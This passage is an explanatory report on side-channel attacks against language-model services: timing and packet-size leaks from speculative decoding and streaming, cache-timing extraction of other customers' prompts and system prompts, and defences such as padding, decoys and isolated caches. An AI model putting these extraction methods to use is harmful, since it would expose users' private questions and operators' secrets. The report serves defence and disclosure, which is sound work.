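Carlini and Nasr's active attack requires more control. The attacker can add text to the victim's message but cannot read the message or the reply. Carlini and Nasr give the example of a company that sells a research tool built on someone else's model. The company writes the template around the user's question and can time the encrypted traffic, but the question stays private on the user's device.

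In the experiment, the hidden message contained a number and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker added a question, such as whether the first digit was 7, worded so that the main model could answer it but the draft model could not. The draft model always guessed "no". If that was correct, the main model accepted it and the second token could follow at once. If the digit was 7, the main model rejected the "no" and the guesses after it, so the second token came late. The attacker could therefore infer the answer from the delay before the second token.

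The question had to be worded so that the more capable model could handle it and the less capable one could not. A plain question produced the right timing signal only 56.2% of the time. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase it over ten rounds, keeping the most successful versions, for about $0.20. The best version worked 97.2% of the time on a main model with 7 billion parameters, and the same search against a model with 70 billion reached 99.3%. By asking about each digit in turn, the attacker can reduce the possible numbers to a manageable list. A different test showed how to choose from such a list. By combining the timings from 100 added instructions, the attack identified without error which of a known set of prompts the victim had sent.

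Carlini and Nasr present the method as a way to recover personal data such as phone and credit card numbers. They tested it on open-source systems that they ran themselves, using whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as the secrets. The attacker has to make the victim's device send the same secret many times, which an ordinary eavesdropper cannot do.

### Fingerprinting questions and copying a datastore

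Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, count tokens per cycle instead of measuring delays. They imagine a medical chatbot that answers a limited set of questions. The eavesdropper sends each question up to 30 times, records the sequence of packet sizes, and trains a classifier to identify the question from that sequence. Guessing at random among 50 questions would be right 2% of the time.

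The accuracy depended on where the server got its guesses and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

| Method | Source of the guesses | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Matching passages in a stored collection of text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller language model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences collected during generation | 91.6% | 61.2% |
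| EAGLE | The main model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

More randomness makes the answer vary between runs, and the pattern of right and wrong guesses varies with it. REST barely changed, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its pronounced patterns.

These scores require the attacker to have trained the classifier on the victim's exact question. When the researchers reworded the test questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. In another test, they trained the classifier on a list of common diseases compiled without using the victim's questions, and counted a guess as correct if the disease had similar symptoms. The attack succeeded 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for picking a disease from the list at random, so an eavesdropper with this much knowledge would get a hint about the user's illness but usually guess wrong.

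The EAGLE results come from vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running on a cloud machine more than 1,500 miles from the user. The attack was 77.6% accurate using packet sizes and 14.4% accurate using the gaps between packets. Under a simulated heavy load, the timing attack's accuracy fell to 6.4%. The size-based scores are the same to the decimal with and without the load, which suggests that Wei and colleagues assumed they would hold and did not measure them again. Size-based accuracy may also fall under load, because the server in this test sent each token separately and the attack had to group packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of one another.

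Wei and colleagues claim in their conclusion that their accuracy exceeded 90% on both local and remote models. A 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, attributes both this figure and the datastore leak to "production vLLM deployments". In the experiments, however, accuracy above 90% and the datastore leak both came from research prototypes on the researchers' own hardware.

An ordinary user can carry out the datastore attack without eavesdropping. REST looks up the text written so far in a stored collection and proposes whatever followed it there. When several tokens arrive together, the user can conclude that the accepted ones appear in the collection, which might contain a company's documents or earlier customers' conversations. The most productive strategy was to ask the model to continue phrases that had already leaked, which yielded 35,000 different sequences in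 20 minutes and 200,000 in three hours. Wei and colleagues reported a leak rate of over 25 tokens a second.

The collection in this test was a public set of 120,000 conversations, used in place of confidential data. The attack is also limited because the main model accepts only words that it might have written anyway. The attack can confirm that a common phrase is in the collection, but it would not reveal an account number that the model is unlikely to produce, unless something in the prompt made that number more likely.

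### Which services have changed

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Wiretapping LLMs*, studied private attributes in medical and financial applications. According to the NetEcho study, they trained classifiers on the burst patterns from speculative decoding and recovered about 70% of conversation topics. Zhang and colleagues used only the number of tokens per group to try to identify which of ten diseases or ten types of legal clause was involved, and their results varied between services.

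| Service | Medical topic | Legal topic |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with up to six guessed tokens | 77.7% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek website | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the burst pattern had almost disappeared from OpenAI's API. Zhang and colleagues note that this conflicts with the earlier result and suggest that OpenAI had either added other optimisations or rearranged its packets to obscure the pattern. About 98% of the packets carried exactly two tokens, whatever the text. The same API still leaked token lengths.

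Carlini and Nasr's results for the ChatGPT website are now mostly of historical interest. By October 2025, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites were grouping tokens and padding the packets, a defence that the next section examines. Zhang and colleagues counted these sites as protected and did not attack them. DeepSeek's website, by contrast, did not hide the bursts that its multi-token prediction produced. An organisation that runs its own model can reintroduce the leak by switching on speculative decoding, even if it previously used a commercial service that had fixed the problem.

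### What the length of an answer reveals

Even when a service sends its whole answer at once, its response time can reveal roughly how many tokens the answer contains, because each token takes about the same time to generate. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) found a correlation of at least 0.987 between token count and total time on models they ran themselves. For GPT-4o the correlation was 0.37, probably because of other customers' requests and optimisations such as speculative decoding.

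In a translation service, the token count can reveal the target language. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, tend to have long tokens for languages common in their training data and to break other languages into smaller pieces. Suppose two translations are each 300 bytes long, but one needs 75 tokens and the other 150. At 20 milliseconds a token, the first takes 1.5 seconds and the second 3. The eavesdropper can see both the size and the delay, and can therefore estimate

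token density = bytes in the answer / number of tokens ∝ bytes in the answer / time taken.

The attack combines this density with the ratio of the answer's length to the request's, since the same sentence is longer in some languages than in others. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie profiled three translation models with 1,000 sentences for each target language, then tried to identify the target language of 50 requests from one user. There were nine to twelve possible languages. With the user's machine in Ohio and the server in Oregon, the average precision from timing was 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3% for the three models.

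Scores varied widely between languages. Chinese and Russian scored 100% on every model, while Portuguese scored 34% on one of them because its profile is similar to those of related languages. Scores also rose with the number of observed requests, from 48% for one request to 82.5% for 50 in a test on one model with exact token counts. A user's preferred language can point to nationality or ethnicity, so the result may be sensitive even though the eavesdropper learns nothing else about the text.

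The same method can reveal a classifier's decision if the model also explains it. A bank might use a model to label messages as suspicious or routine and give a reason for each label. If the reasons for "suspicious" are usually longer, a slow answer suggests the model flagged the message. The attacker sends sample inputs to learn what length separates the two labels, adjusts for the size of the input, and then times the victim's requests.

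Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tested this on 12 tasks with two possible labels, where guessing would be right half the time. When the examples in the prompt had equally long explanations for both labels, inferring the label from exact token counts succeeded 63% to 67% of the time on average on Google's Gemma2-9B. The rate rose by about 15 percentage points when the examples exaggerated the model's tendency to give longer explanations for one label. With such examples, a remote attack on GPT-4o using only timing and input length succeeded 74.7% of the time. The most reliable version sent probe requests every minute to allow for changes in server load.

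The researchers' own servers handled one request at a time during the tests, and a busy server would produce noisier timings. The principle probably applies more widely, because different tasks call for answers of different lengths. In Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark, the total volume of the response alone revealed the category of a prompt 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

An operator can switch off speculative decoding, but the link between length and time is part of how these models generate text. The operator can instead try to make the answers similar in length. Asking for a 60-word explanation reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9%, but on Gemma2-9B the rate stayed at about 80%. Examples that gave the longer explanation to the label the model usually explained briefly worked better on Gemma2-9B and brought the average success rate down to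 55%.

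## Hiding traffic patterns with padding, batching and decoy packets

A provider can also change how its answers travel over the network without changing the answers. The main methods hide different signals.

| Defence | What it hides | What an eavesdropper still sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact size of each packet | Timing, the number of packets, the approximate total size | Some extra data |
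| Padding to a fixed size | All differences in packet size | Timing and the number of packets | Much more data |
| Batching (several tokens per packet) | The length and timing of single tokens | The length and timing of each group | Text appears later and in larger jumps |
| Decoy packets | Which packets carry text | A blurred version of the original pattern | Two to three times the traffic |
| Constant-rate sending | Packet sizes and the gaps between packets | When the transmission starts and stops | Extra data and some delay |
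| No streaming | The whole sequence of sizes and gaps | Total size and total time | The user waits for the full answer |

### Random padding

Cloudflare added random padding to its AI products in March 2024. Each message in the stream now has an extra field, "p", containing a random number of characters. In Cloudflare's example, the two-character token " a" comes with 29 characters of padding and the nine-character token " southern" with only two, so the shorter token produces the longer message. Customers did not have to change their software.

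Microsoft tested a similar field on its hosted version of GPT-4o mini by comparing traffic with and without the padding. Its topic classifier's AUPRC score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, which Microsoft reports as a 4.5-point drop. The test covered one model and one type of classifier. Microsoft suggests that the classifier could still use timing and the way sizes add up over an answer.

An eavesdropper can estimate the total length of a long answer despite random padding, because the variations in padding partly cancel out across packets. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens, each in its own packet with 0 to 32 bytes of padding. The padding totals about 6,400 bytes, with a typical error of only 190 bytes. The text itself is about 1,800 characters, so an eavesdropper who subtracts the expected padding can estimate its length to within roughly 10%. They can also count the packets to get the exact number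 of tokens.

Microsoft still considers that, with its padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk. A drop of 4.5 points could have that effect, because the two hosted versions of GPT-4o mini differed by about that much and had very different projected precision for a rare topic. Microsoft did not publish the same projection for padded traffic, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

### Why repetition weakens random padding

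If an eavesdropper sees the same response many times, the random part averages out. Padding drawn evenly from 0 to 32 bytes has 33 possible lengths, an average of 16 bytes and a standard deviation of

√((33² − 1)/12) ≈ 9.5 bytes.

The average of n observations has a standard deviation of 9.5/√n bytes, or about 1 byte after 100 observations. The eavesdropper can therefore subtract the average padding (16 bytes) and the size of the wrapper from the observed average, and usually estimate the token's length to within a byte or two.

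Looking for the smallest packet works even better. Each response has a 1 in 33 chance of adding no padding to a given token. Over 100 responses, the chance of at least one unpadded packet is 1 − (32/33)¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, and that packet's size reveals the token's length exactly.

Both methods need the same text in the same place each time. Someone listening on a café's Wi-Fi normally sees a conversation once, and a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random will answer a repeated question differently. Repeats are more likely when software sends the requests. A bank's internal dashboard might request a summary of the same customer file whenever an employee opens it, with the model set to give the same answer each time. An attacker might also find a way to make the victim's device repeat a request. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) notes that repetition lets an attacker average out random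 padding in BREACH, an older attack that recovers secrets from the sizes of compressed web pages.

Tests confirm that repeating a question to a language model can produce similar traffic. Zhang and colleagues sent the same questions twice and found only minor differences in DeepSeek's traffic. Wei and colleagues compared the number of tokens in each step of speculative decoding, with randomness set low. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two runs of the same prompt scored between 0.9 and 1, while runs of different prompts scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

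### Padding to a fixed size

An attacker learns nothing from averaging packet sizes if every packet is the same size. The provider has to pad the whole packet rather than each token, because a packet with three equally padded tokens is still larger than a packet with one. Wei and colleagues found that an attack on speculative decoding remained more than 50% accurate after they hid the lengths of individual tokens.

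They report the following results for defences against that attack:

| Defence | Reduction in the attack's accuracy | Size of the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Batching tokens from several steps | Up to 50% | Unchanged |
| Random padding | 70% | Up to 8.7 times as large |
| Padding to a fixed size | 98% | 230 times as large |

At about 4.5 characters per token, a factor of 230 comes to roughly a kilobyte per packet if each packet holds one token. A 400-token answer would then take up about 400 kilobytes, as much as a photograph on a web page. That is minor for one user on a fast connection, but a provider would pay to send the extra data with every answer.

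Fixed-size padding does not hide timing, so its effectiveness depends on how the service sends tokens. When Zhang and colleagues simulated padding, their topic classifier could use only the number of tokens in each group. On ten medical topics, its accuracy fell from 94% to 73% for DeepSeek's API, where group size varies with the text. For GPT-4o's API, where group size hardly varies, accuracy fell from 73% to about chance.

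### Batching

A server that sends five tokens together reveals their combined length and one arrival time, instead of five separate lengths and arrival times. If each token takes 20 milliseconds to generate, the first token in each group waits 80 milliseconds for the other four, and new text appears ten times a second instead of 50. Larger groups are more noticeable, and with 50 tokens in each, the screen would update only once a second.

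Microsoft simulated batching by merging packets in traffic it had already recorded. For most of the models it tried, merging packets in groups of five or more removed most of the risk. The exception was GPT-4o mini, where the attack's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, which Microsoft could not explain.

Services that already grouped their tokens were still exposed. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message, far more than Qwen2.5 Plus or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack still scored 83.5%. In Microsoft's projection for a rare topic, however, at most 0.4% of the Gemini 1.5 Flash conversations that the attack flagged would have been about that topic. An observer could not use the attack to search for a rare topic, but it might still help someone who already suspected a particular person.

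### Decoy packets

Decoy packets let the server send each token as soon as it is ready. The server adds fake packets of realistic sizes at random moments, and the user's software discards them. Microsoft simulated about two decoys for every average gap between real packets, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Its classifiers had either timing or sizes to work with, and scored as follows:

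| Model and host | Timing only, before | Timing only, after | Sizes only, before | Sizes only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 83.6% | 75.9% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 81.1% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 79.6% | 75.9% | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 72.0% | 95.1% | 84.3% |
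| Grok 3 mini beta (xAI) | 70.4% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 64.4% | 64.6% | 95.3% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Microsoft) | 63.7% | 60.9% | 87.8% | 70.8% |

The decoys made a large difference to the score based on packet sizes alone for Grok and DeepSeek-R1, but almost none for Gemini. With both signals together, the score for GPT-4o mini fell from 98.1% to 93.3%. Random padding achieved about the same drop on Microsoft's version of the model while adding much less data.

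Zhang and colleagues tried smaller numbers of decoys, made by copying real packets to random positions. With up to one decoy for every five real packets, the attack's accuracy fell by an average of 2%. This average includes one test on a model served with vLLM, in which accuracy dropped to 30%. With as many decoys as real packets, the attack was 12% to 15% accurate on DeepSeek's API, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but still 33% to 39% accurate on a chatbot built on a GPT model.

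### Constant-rate sending and turning streaming off

A server could instead send packets of one size at fixed intervals, filling them with padding when it has no text ready. At 1,000 bytes every 50 milliseconds, a ten-second answer would use 200 kilobytes. The eavesdropper would see the same packet sizes and timing whatever the model wrote, but could still tell how long the answer took from when the packets stopped. To hide that as well, the server would have to keep sending for a standard time, such as 30 seconds, even after a one-line answer.

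Microsoft prefers decoys because constant-rate sending can delay tokens that are ready, but it did not test constant-rate sending. Its review of earlier work mentions a compromise called NetShaper, a network device that adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. NetShaper puts a mathematical limit on how much the traffic can reveal, and operators can loosen this limit to reduce overhead.

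Turning streaming off is simpler and uses less bandwidth, because the answer needs one wrapper instead of hundreds. But instead of seeing the first words almost at once, the user waits eight seconds for a 400-token answer at 20 milliseconds a token. The eavesdropper can still measure the total size and time, which were enough to identify the target language in the translation attack. *Where the Savings Go* points out that turning streaming off also doesn't stop another customer from timing a shared cache, because that attacker needs only the first token of each answer.

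Pouryousef and colleagues argue that a defence has to reshape the traffic as a whole. Their classifier identified the model 96% of the time, and it was equally accurate when they removed either its packet-size features or its timing features. The test understates how much padding would help, because the classifier kept its measurements of bursts, which include both bytes and durations, and real padding would have changed those too.

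### What providers changed

Microsoft began notifying providers of the Whisper Leak attack in June 2025 and held back its paper until November. Microsoft says it notified 28 providers, but the 28 models in its results came from 11 hosts, so it may have counted models rather than providers.

- OpenAI deployed its fix in August 2025. It adds a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text, to each streamed message.
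- xAI also addressed the problem in August, but Microsoft does not describe how.
- Mistral followed in September with a field called "p", which has a similar effect.
- Microsoft rated the risk as moderate and added OpenAI's kind of padding to the models it hosts in October.

Other providers declined, "citing various rationales", and several never replied. Microsoft does not name them or give their reasons. Its account ends in November 2025, so a customer who wants to know a particular provider's position in 2026 can ask the provider directly, or record a streamed answer and check whether packet sizes still vary with token length.

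OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for Java programmers, says that padding is on by default and adds a small amount of data. Developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Class*, a page for Ruby programmers, describes the same setting for another OpenAI interface. Both pages say the padding is meant to normalise the size of messages, whereas Microsoft describes text of random length. If OpenAI's padding makes all messages the same size, averaging would not reveal the token lengths.

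In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad API traffic. OpenAI had introduced its own padding by then, so the paper's results for OpenAI's API may predate it. Zhang and colleagues also warned that extra fields could cause problems for software that expects the standard format. Cloudflare's experience suggests that most programs ignore an unknown field, but a strict one might reject the message.

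### What a customer can do

A model supplier's padding covers only the supplier's own connection. If a bank builds a chatbot on the supplier's model, the connection between the bank and its customer can still leak token lengths to someone on the customer's Wi-Fi. Zhang and colleagues found that popular tools for building chat websites did not support padding. A bank that uses such a tool would have to add padding itself or send the whole answer at once.

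A bank can also route requests through a service that adds padding. Cloudflare's AI Gateway pads streamed answers from any supported provider, including providers that have no fix of their own. This protects the connection from the gateway to the bank, but not the one from the provider to the gateway, and the bank has to trust Cloudflare with its conversations.

Microsoft suggests that users concerned about privacy connect through a VPN, which sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server. Someone on the local Wi-Fi can no longer directly see which service the user contacts. But an ordinary VPN does little to change packet sizes and timing, so a classifier may still recognise a chatbot's answer, especially when nothing else is using the tunnel. The VPN company and anyone between its server and the chatbot can see the same traffic patterns as an internet provider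 would.

A private line between a bank's data centre and its model supplier keeps the traffic off the public internet. The company that runs the line can still measure the traffic, and so can an intruder on the bank's own network. The line also doesn't protect a customer who reaches the bank's app over public Wi-Fi.

Customers can also vary their requests. When Pouryousef and colleagues added extra instructions around each prompt, their classifier's accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93% to 70%. Changing the temperature setting lowered it to between 75% and 89%. The classifier was trained on unaltered requests, so an attacker who trained one on altered requests might recover some of the lost accuracy. The test measured only whether the classifier could identify the model, not whether it could identify the topic of the conversation.

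## Leaks between customers who share a model server

Padding and batching disguise an answer as it crosses the network, but they don't protect against another customer of the same service, who can mount an attack just by timing the answers to their own requests.

### How prefix caching speeds up an answer

The time that prefix caching saves depends on how much of the prompt the server has already processed. Suppose a server processes 10,000 tokens a second. A 1,000-token prompt then takes 100 milliseconds. If the server already holds the keys and values for the first 900 tokens, it only has to process the last 100, which takes 10 milliseconds.

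The match has to begin at the first token because each token's keys and values depend on every token before it. If two prompts differ in their first word, the server can't reuse anything, even when the rest is identical.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites savings from caching of up to 90% in cost and 85% in delay for long prompts on Anthropic's Claude. Providers keep cached text for periods ranging from five minutes for Claude to hours or days for DeepSeek, according to *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). If customers share the cache, a fast answer to text the attacker has never sent means that someone else sent it within that period.

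### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

If the cache matches text token by token, an attacker who knows how a victim's prompt begins can guess the secret tokens that follow one at a time. The attacker sends the known beginning plus one candidate token and checks whether the answer starts slightly sooner. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding the first secret token takes at most 50,000 tests, and the attacker then moves on to the second. Ten tokens take at most 500,000 tests, compared with about 10⁴⁷ possible combinations if the attacker had to guess all ten at once. The attacker needs far fewer tests if a language model ranks the candidates by plausibility.

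Many servers make this harder by storing the cache in blocks of several tokens. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how they label the blocks:

h₀ = H(tokens in block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j),

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short identifier. Changing one token changes the identifier of its block and of every later block. The server reuses only whole blocks, so a guess with 15 of 16 tokens right looks the same as one with none right. The serving program vLLM uses 16-token blocks. If all ten secret tokens fall inside one block, the attacker has to guess them together, which brings back the 10⁴⁷ combinations.

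Blocks give less protection when the secret has few possible values. If the prompt is a form with a patient's name and illness, and the attacker has lists of 500 names and 500 illnesses, there are only 250,000 combinations to test, however many tokens the name and illness take up. A hit on a whole block also saves more time than a hit on one token. Song and colleagues propose sharing only groups of at least two, three or four tokens. They expect this to raise the number of guesses an attack needs but also to make each test more reliable.

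### Four published attacks

| Attack | Signal | What the attacker needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | Time to first token | Similar prompts to train on, and many repeated tests | 89% accuracy at about 111 requests per token |
| PromptPeek | Order in which a batch of answers returns | A server that favours requests with the longest cached match | 95% to 99% success at 148 to 306 requests per token |
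| InputSnatch | Time to first token | Knowledge of the prompt's template | 43% to 100% success across 13 legal subjects |
| OptiLeak | Order of answers, or time to first token | The same kind of server for the order signal, and a model trained to guess | 68% to 82% of sensitive tokens within 10,000 guesses |

The figures for PromptPeek and *InputSnatch* (2024) come from Chu and colleagues' summary, and those for OptiLeak come from tests in *Mirage*. Each attack had a different target, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks.

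Early Bird targets the system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer puts before every question. Song and colleagues ran a chatbot on a local network, using the serving program SGLang and a 70-billion-parameter model. The attacker sends the chatbot an ordinary message, which makes the server cache the system prompt. The attacker then sends a guess at the prompt's opening directly to the model and asks for a one-token answer.

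A single timing recognised 88% of hits but also mistook 10% of misses for hits, which was not reliable enough. The researchers therefore timed each guess ten times and compared it each time with a request that was certain to miss. This raised the detection rate to 99% and cut false alarms to 0.3%. Each guess thus takes 20 requests, and the attack needed 5.57 guesses per token on average.

Each test also makes the server cache the attacker's own guess, so the next test of the same text will be fast even if the victim never sent it. Song and colleagues cleared the cache between measurements by sending 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which took five seconds and worked in all 10,000 trials. They could then make the chatbot cache its system prompt again. An attacker trying to recover another customer's one-off question cannot use this method, because clearing the cache also removes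 the cached question.

The 89% accuracy doesn't mean that the attack recovered 89% of the system prompts. The researchers gave up on a token position after 80 wrong guesses. The attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens per prompt from the 100 prompts, out of 200, on which it did best. The longest recovery was 81 tokens from the instructions of a travel-planning assistant and took 10,260 requests.

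*I Know What You Asked*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, describes an attack called PromptPeek. It exploits an optional scheduling rule in SGLang that puts the request with the longest cached match first. The attacker sends a batch of guesses surrounded by dummy requests and sees which guess comes back ahead of its turn. This order is easier to detect than a timing difference of a fraction of a millisecond, but the attack fails on a server that handles requests in order of arrival. OptiLeak, from 2026, uses the same signal and improves the guesses through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures.

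InputSnatch fills in a known template one field at a time. Song and colleagues note that it can extract 16-token blocks from vLLM only if the attacker knows the fixed text around the secret.

### Caches of similar questions

InputSnatch and Early Bird also attack semantic caches, which store whole answers and reuse them when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. "Recommend a comedy movie" might receive the answer written for "give me suggestions for a comedy movie". A hit takes milliseconds because the server doesn't run the model, while a miss can take seconds.

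Cache hits return so much faster than misses that the attacker needs few measurements to tell them apart. Song and colleagues did so with 81.4% accuracy after one trial and 95.4% after five, using the default settings of GPTCache, a popular semantic cache. The attacker doesn't have to guess a question's exact wording, because the cache also matches similar questions. For the same reason, a hit reveals only the subject of someone's question and not its text.

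*Mirage* tested a semantic cache with 40 medical topics. An attacker identified which of ten candidate topics another user had asked about in 96% to 99% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing. With all 40 topics as candidates, the attacker succeeded in 54% to 62% of trials, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Song and colleagues suggest removing personal details from a question before the cache searches for similar ones. In early tests, this added about 4% to the processing time. It hides who asked about an illness, but an attacker can still learn from the cache that someone asked. A more basic problem with sharing a semantic cache between customers is that a hit gives the second customer an answer written for the first.

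### The audit of commercial providers

Most of the attacks so far ran on servers that the researchers controlled. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. The researchers submitted one prompt from an account that stood in for the victim, then submitted a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account and timed how long the answer took to start. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for new random prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44.

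They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, accounts in different organisations shared a cache:

- Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate shared it for Llama chat models.
- OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure shared it for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search.

Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. The number of cached tokens that DeepSeek reports with each answer showed that it kept users' caches separate. The audit could not detect DeepSeek's cache from timing, so other providers for which it found no cache may still have had one.

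Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service.

Gu and colleagues found no cache sharing between organisations at Anthropic or between users at DeepSeek. This qualifies a claim by Song and colleagues that their attacks could affect services including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI because they share caches. A cache shared within one organisation can still leak information between its members.

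The audit also shows that these attacks are harder on a real service than in the laboratory. Detection was reliable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more but no better than chance when the matching text was short. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token, so they could not reconstruct prompts token by token. They do not rule out such attacks, and they expect known templates with blanks for personal details to be easier targets.

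A cache can also leak the provider's secrets. A server can reuse cached work on the beginning of a prompt only if the model processes each token without using later ones. The audit found this kind of reuse in OpenAI's embedding model, which revealed that the model works this way, a detail OpenAI had not published.

### How much depends on the model

*Mirage* ran three of the attacks on models of different sizes, with no defence in place. Early Bird had to find one token among 467 possibilities, InputSnatch a name and an illness, each from a list of 500, and OptiLeak individual sensitive tokens. The success rates are for up to 10,000 guesses.

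| Model | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The two attacks that measure time were much more successful on larger models. A larger model does more work for each token, so a cache hit saves more time. Song and colleagues estimate that, on the same graphics card, processing one token takes at least 0.045 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.45 milliseconds for one with 70 billion. OptiLeak, which uses the order of the answers, shows no such trend, although *Mirage* describes all three attacks as more severe on larger models.

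Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and detection when they tested Llama models at Fireworks. This may be because a cache hit on a long passage is easy to detect on any model, whereas a hit on one token can't be distinguished from noise on a small one.

The *Mirage* tests favoured the attacker because the server handled one request at a time and its cache matched single tokens instead of blocks. A busy service with 16-token blocks would probably leak less to these attacks.

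### Separate and salted caches

The simplest defence is to give each tenant a separate cache. A salt achieves the same result within one cache. The server adds a secret value for each tenant to the first hash,

h₀ = H(salt, tokens in block 0),

and since every later hash depends on the first, identical text from two tenants never matches.

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, shares only text that it classifies as harmless. Each new block of text starts as private to the customer who sent it. SafeKV then uses fixed rules to find patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, a small language model to find less obvious personal details, and a large model to classify the doubtful cases. These checks run in the background, so the customer does not wait for them. If the pattern of requests for a shared block later looks like probing, the system makes the block private again.

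The next table gives each defence's worst result across the three models in *Mirage*'s tests. The last two columns show the time to first token on Llama-3-8B when 64 tenants legitimately use the same sensitive text.

| Defence | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak | Wait at 8 requests a second | Wait at 16 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 81.8% | 86 ms | 542 ms |
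| Separate caches | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| Salted caches | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SafeKV | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 91 ms | 611 ms |

Separate caches add almost no delay on a quiet server. Near full capacity, the wait more than triples because the server has to process the same text again for each tenant. SafeKV is almost as slow in this case because it classifies the text as sensitive and stops sharing it. On public text, separate and salted caches both made the 14-billion-parameter model about 45% slower to start answering, while SafeKV had little effect.

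The speed a provider loses by giving each customer a separate cache depends on how much text customers' prompts share. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. Chu and colleagues measured reuse in three public datasets, with mixed results. In a set of long conversations, 31% of the text could be reused within a user's own requests and 9% between users. In a set of prompts for standard tasks, the figures were 0% and 63%. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion.

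Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV removed up to 41% of the delay that isolation added and processed up to 2.66 times as many requests. Its security depends on the classifier. Even a harmless document can reveal a private question. If a bank's assistant retrieves a public guide to personal insolvency, anyone who can tell that the guide is in the cache learns that a customer has been asking about insolvency.

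### Mirage

Mirage leaves the shared cache in place and disguises a hit only when someone appears to be probing. Each test reveals little more than a hit or a miss, which is at most one bit, while a token chosen uniformly at random from 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits. The attacker therefore has to try many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users seldom do.

By default, Mirage lets the first new continuation of a sensitive text through at full speed. A second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown for that text. A gateway between the server and the customer then holds back each answer until almost all genuine misses would have arrived, and delays every later token by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the next few would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. The gateway also shuffles the order of answers to requests sent together, which removes the signal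 OptiLeak uses.

With Mirage, an ordinary first visitor waited 150 milliseconds, the same as without the defence, while an attacker waited 418 milliseconds. Delaying every sensitive request would have made everyone wait about 417 milliseconds. Because the graphics card never repeats work under Mirage, a busy server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as it did with separate caches.

The defence hides the difference between cache hits and misses well, but not perfectly. *Mirage* trained classifiers to tell them apart using the timing of all the tokens in an answer. On the largest model, the defence lowered the classifiers' score from 0.98 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

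How well the defence works also depends on whose requests it counts together. With one count for everybody, harmless users of a popular document triggered the lockdown, and Mirage delayed 93% of their requests. In a simulation, a separate count for each logged-in user removed these delays, but an attacker with several accounts would presumably then get one undisguised test from each.

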